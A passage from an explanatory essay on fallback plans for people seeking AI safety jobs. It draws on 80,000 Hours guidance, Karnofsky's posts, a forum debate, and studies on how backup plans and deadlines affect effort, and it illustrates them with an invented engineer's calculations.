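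But employers can report a shortage while most applicants still fail to get in. People in effective altruism once described the movement as short of talent. Richard Ngo wrote in *The career and the community* (2019) that this had misled talented people, particularly recent graduates, who could not find jobs in the movement and became disillusioned.

People who lack experience can build skills elsewhere, and most of the fallbacks that 80,000 Hours suggests are ways to do this, such as the year or two in a startup or in government. Todd's example in the interview is Jess Whittlestone, who studied philosophy at Oxford. She took a job in evidence-based policy at the Behavioural Insights Team, moved from there into AI ethics and policy, and eventually led the AI policy team at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. This is a single success, so it doesn't show how often people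 who take this route get back into AI safety.

Giving up the aim gets much less attention. The 80,000 Hours primer says that not everyone should work on AI, and that people can support the work in their spare time or choose a different problem. Someone who stays in her present job can also help others think clearly about the issue. But the primer doesn't say how to tell when reapplying has become pointless. So when the engineer takes a two-year job, she could set a second condition, such as stopping for good if she sends ten applications in autumn 2028 and none leads to an interview.

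### What goes into a fallback plan

The career guide from 80,000 Hours illustrates its A/B/Z plan with Megan Cansfield, who studied Chinese at the University of Michigan and then went to the Yenching Academy in Beijing. She wanted to reduce risks involving both AI and conflict between great powers. Her Plan A was to become an expert in relations between governments and advise on AI treaties. To get there, she would work her way up in the US government and ideally join a think tank or an international affairs publication. Her Plan B was a consulting firm focused on China or Asia, or another job in national security or the public sector. These jobs suited her less, but there were more of them. Her Plan Z was to return to her earlier work in corporate investigations.

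Her Plan A went well. While still in China, she got a job as a social media analyst for the US Embassy in Beijing. She advised the US cybersecurity agency in 2024 and won a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2025. Her case therefore shows how to write the three plans, but not how well a Plan B works when someone needs it.

Her Plan Z was corporate investigations. According to the guide, that work tends to thrive in recessions, so it would probably still be there if a bad economy had ruined her other plans. The engineer's three plans, by contrast, all depend on companies wanting people who write code, and all three could fail together if AI agents reduce that demand. She would be safer if at least one plan relied on another of her skills, such as managing people or dealing with financial regulators.

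The guide also recommends looking for ways to make the attempt itself less risky. Bill Gates, who has a reputation as a bold dropout, had already made sales before he considered leaving Harvard, and he negotiated a year's leave. The engineer could likewise ask her employer for six months of unpaid leave before she resigns. If the fallback would be unacceptable to her, the guide advises changing Plan A and spending some time building a safety net first.

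In February 2023, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave another reason to take an ordinary job. He wrote in *Jobs that can help with the most important century* that it was bad to rush into an AI job that fits only moderately well, and better, if necessary, to stay out of AI-related jobs while building skills and waiting for a great fit. One of his examples was information security, where AI companies had trouble hiring good people and a newcomer could learn from a large community of professionals who work on other things. For the engineer, a security job at a bank could be a better Plan B than another year of studying alone.

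Some skills also remain useful when people change their minds about which problem to work on. In the 2021 interview *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, Karnofsky gave the example of someone who rises through a government bureaucracy. She finds out whether she is good at it, and keeps the skill if she later moves to another cause.

When Karnofsky gave his advice in 2023, a delay seemed to matter less. He put the chance of AI that could automate scientific research within about 15 years at more than 10%, whereas Todd wrote two years later that AGI might arrive in three to five years. There were also fewer jobs in 2023. By January 2024, Karnofsky's *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century* pointed to a good number of openings for people who knew little about AI. So the case for waiting years is weaker now, though the argument against taking work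 that fits poorly still holds. The 80,000 Hours primer, which takes short timelines seriously, still says it is probably better to excel at something for two years than to be mediocre at something directly related to AI for four.

### How much help people get with a backup

*Towards Better EA Career Advice*, written by a forum user called lexande in about 2018, argued that the careers recommended to effective altruists are so competitive that the vast majority of people will end up on their backup plans. Lexande also argued that most people need a good backup before they will take the risk at all, and complained that the 80,000 Hours website had almost no concrete advice on making one.

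80,000 Hours replied in the same thread that its planning tool already took readers through a Plan B and a Plan Z. It said that the details vary by person and that ordinary careers advice often covers them. lexande answered that the tool's own examples of a Plan Z could fail too, since a deli might not hire the person and savings might run out, and that nobody seemed to publish acceptance rates for deli jobs. 80,000 Hours accepted that this part of its site could be much better, but doubted that effective altruists most needed advice on getting a job at a deli.

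lexande gave no figures for the claim about the vast majority, though it fits the low acceptance rates at fellowships. The complaint about the website is now only partly fair. The 2026 guide from 80,000 Hours has the Cansfield example, a set of steps for managing risk, and a template with a line for each plan. But it spends only two sentences on Plan B before turning to her. Its examples of a Plan Z still include a friend's sofa, savings and the family home, which not everyone has. The only one it describes as easy to get is teaching English in Asia. For the rest, readers don't learn how long it would take to find the work or how many people manage it.

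The engineer can fill that gap before she resigns. She could ask two recruiters how long people with her experience now take to find a job, and ask her manager whether the company would rehire her. If the recruiters say four months, she should start looking for paid work in May rather than September, or keep four months of savings in reserve.

### Whether a backup weakens the attempt

Some psychologists have found that a backup plan makes people try less hard. In *How backup plans can harm goal pursuit*, Shin and Milkman (2016) ran four experiments in which people unscrambled sentences for a small reward. Before starting, some had to think of another way to get the same benefit in case they failed. Those competing for a free snack, for example, thought about where else on campus they could find free food.

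| Reward | People recruited | Sentences solved with a backup | Sentences solved without one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An energy bar | 160 | 4.21 | 4.48 | −6% |
| Skipping a five-minute task | 119 | 6.67 | 7.23 | −8% |
| Skipping a five-minute task | 368 | 6.80 | 7.14 | −5% |
| One dollar | 134 | 2.38 | 3.32 | −28% |

The two experiments with the five-minute task also had a third group. In one, this group read about easy ways to save five minutes but made no plan. In the other, they listed what they would do with five spare minutes. Both groups did about as well as people who had done neither, so the cause was probably not tiredness or a feeling that the reward was worthless. In the last experiment, people with a backup said they wanted the dollar less, which accounted for part of the difference.

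*First Evidence for "The Backup Plan Paradox"*, by Napolitano and Freund, reports five studies of a related idea, most of them correlational. They defined a backup as another way to reach the same goal, such as a speaker's notes, so their studies did not repeat the earlier experiments. In a simulated negotiation with 204 people, simply having a backup did no harm. People who thought their backup was very useful did worse, because they were more likely to abandon their first approach for it.

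It is hard to know how much of this applies to a career change. The tasks took minutes, the rewards were trivial, and nobody had to decide whether to begin, whereas someone giving up a salary may not begin without a backup. Shin and Milkman also expected the harm mainly where effort decides the result. They thought a backup might lead to better results where luck or other people's decisions matter more. Getting hired in AI safety depends on effort, luck and other people's decisions.

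Even if the harm carries over, it may be worth accepting. In the invented calculation, the engineer had a 62.5% chance of an offer from 15 applications and valued the new job at $25,000 more than her old one. Suppose a backup lowers her chance by 6%, to about 59%, but saves her two months of unemployment, worth $10,000 in pay, if she fails. The lower chance costs her about $940 on average, and with a 41% chance of failing, the saving is worth about $4,100. If the backup lowered her chance by 28%, the largest drop in the experiments, it would cost about $4,400 and save about $5,500.

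In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Research shows backup plans may keep you from achieving your goal*, Shin suggested being more strategic about timing, perhaps by making the backup plan only after doing everything possible to reach the main goal. This is risky for someone living on savings, who may by then need a job within weeks. The engineer could instead settle her Plan B before she resigns and then ignore it until a checkpoint. Fixing a date for switching would also guard against the problem Napolitano and Freund found, because she would know both when to stop and when to keep going.

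She can also make Plan A broader. In another study, Shin and Milkman found that having a second way to reach the same goal strengthened people's commitment to it. If her goal is any useful job in AI safety, then applying for operations jobs alongside engineering ones is part of Plan A and may not have the same drawback.

### Whether deadlines make people quit too soon

A fixed date will sometimes stop a person who would have succeeded a month later. It is still a good rule if people left to themselves usually quit too late, and one large experiment suggests that they do. For *Heads or Tails* (2021), the economist Steven Levitt invited people who were undecided about something to toss a virtual coin on a website. They tossed more than 20,000 coins, some over decisions as serious as whether to quit a job or end a relationship. On the important questions, people whose toss came up for making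 a change were more likely to make it, and were happier six months later, than people whose toss came up for carrying on as before.

Because the coin toss was random, the result can't be explained just by happier people being readier to change. But the participants had chosen to visit a website and toss a coin over their dilemma, so they were probably close to undecided. The result is weak evidence about an engineer who is sure she wants to continue. Levitt also measured happiness, not whether people did more good.

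In February, the change she is unsure about is leaving the payments company, and Levitt's experiment gives her some encouragement to leave. By September, the change is ending her search for AI safety work. If she is still torn when the date comes, the same result is a reason to stop as she planned.

### Who carries the risk

A personal deadline does not address the reasons so many people fail to enter the field in time. Employers have too few senior staff to supervise newcomers, and applicants have increased much faster than places. Asking each applicant to manage this with a savings target and a Plan B can seem to make individuals responsible for the field's failure to plan.

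lexande made a version of this argument in 2019. Someone might spend five to ten years preparing for an operations job in effective altruism, find the field full, and be worse off than if they had never seen the advice. Another participant had replied that a crowded field is good news, because it means more people are working on the problem. lexande answered that 80,000 Hours has a responsibility to the people who trust it with their most important decisions, even where neglecting them would do more good overall.

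In the earlier thread, 80,000 Hours said that it had limited staff and thought it would do more good by finding a small number of people for key roles than by advising graduates in general. It said it deeply regretted demoralising some readers, and added that others had told it the opposite. Its priorities explain why it wrote for a narrow audience, but that doesn't help the people outside that audience who followed the advice anyway.

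Suppose 200 engineers each give up $20,000 in pay for a four-month attempt, and 20 of them get jobs. The field gains 20 people chosen from a large pool. The other 180 lose $3.6 million between them, and employers pay none of it. If all 180 kept trying for a full year without success, they would lose $10.8 million. A four-month deadline would not create any more jobs, but it would spare them two thirds of that loss, so the criticism is not a reason for any one applicant to go without a deadline.

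Those who encourage people to apply could take on more of the cost, as transition grants and paid fellowships already do for some people. Advisers could also publish how many of the people they advise find work in the field, how long it takes, and what happens to the rest. More programmes could report how many applicants reach each stage, as MATS does, and reject people early when they have no realistic chance.

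Good fallback jobs might ease the shortage of senior staff. *The career and the community* recommended that most effective altruists spend the first few years of their careers building career capital instead of working at the movement's own organisations. An engineer who spends two years leading a security team at a bank could return able to supervise other engineers, although she would still need to learn the research side from someone already in the field.
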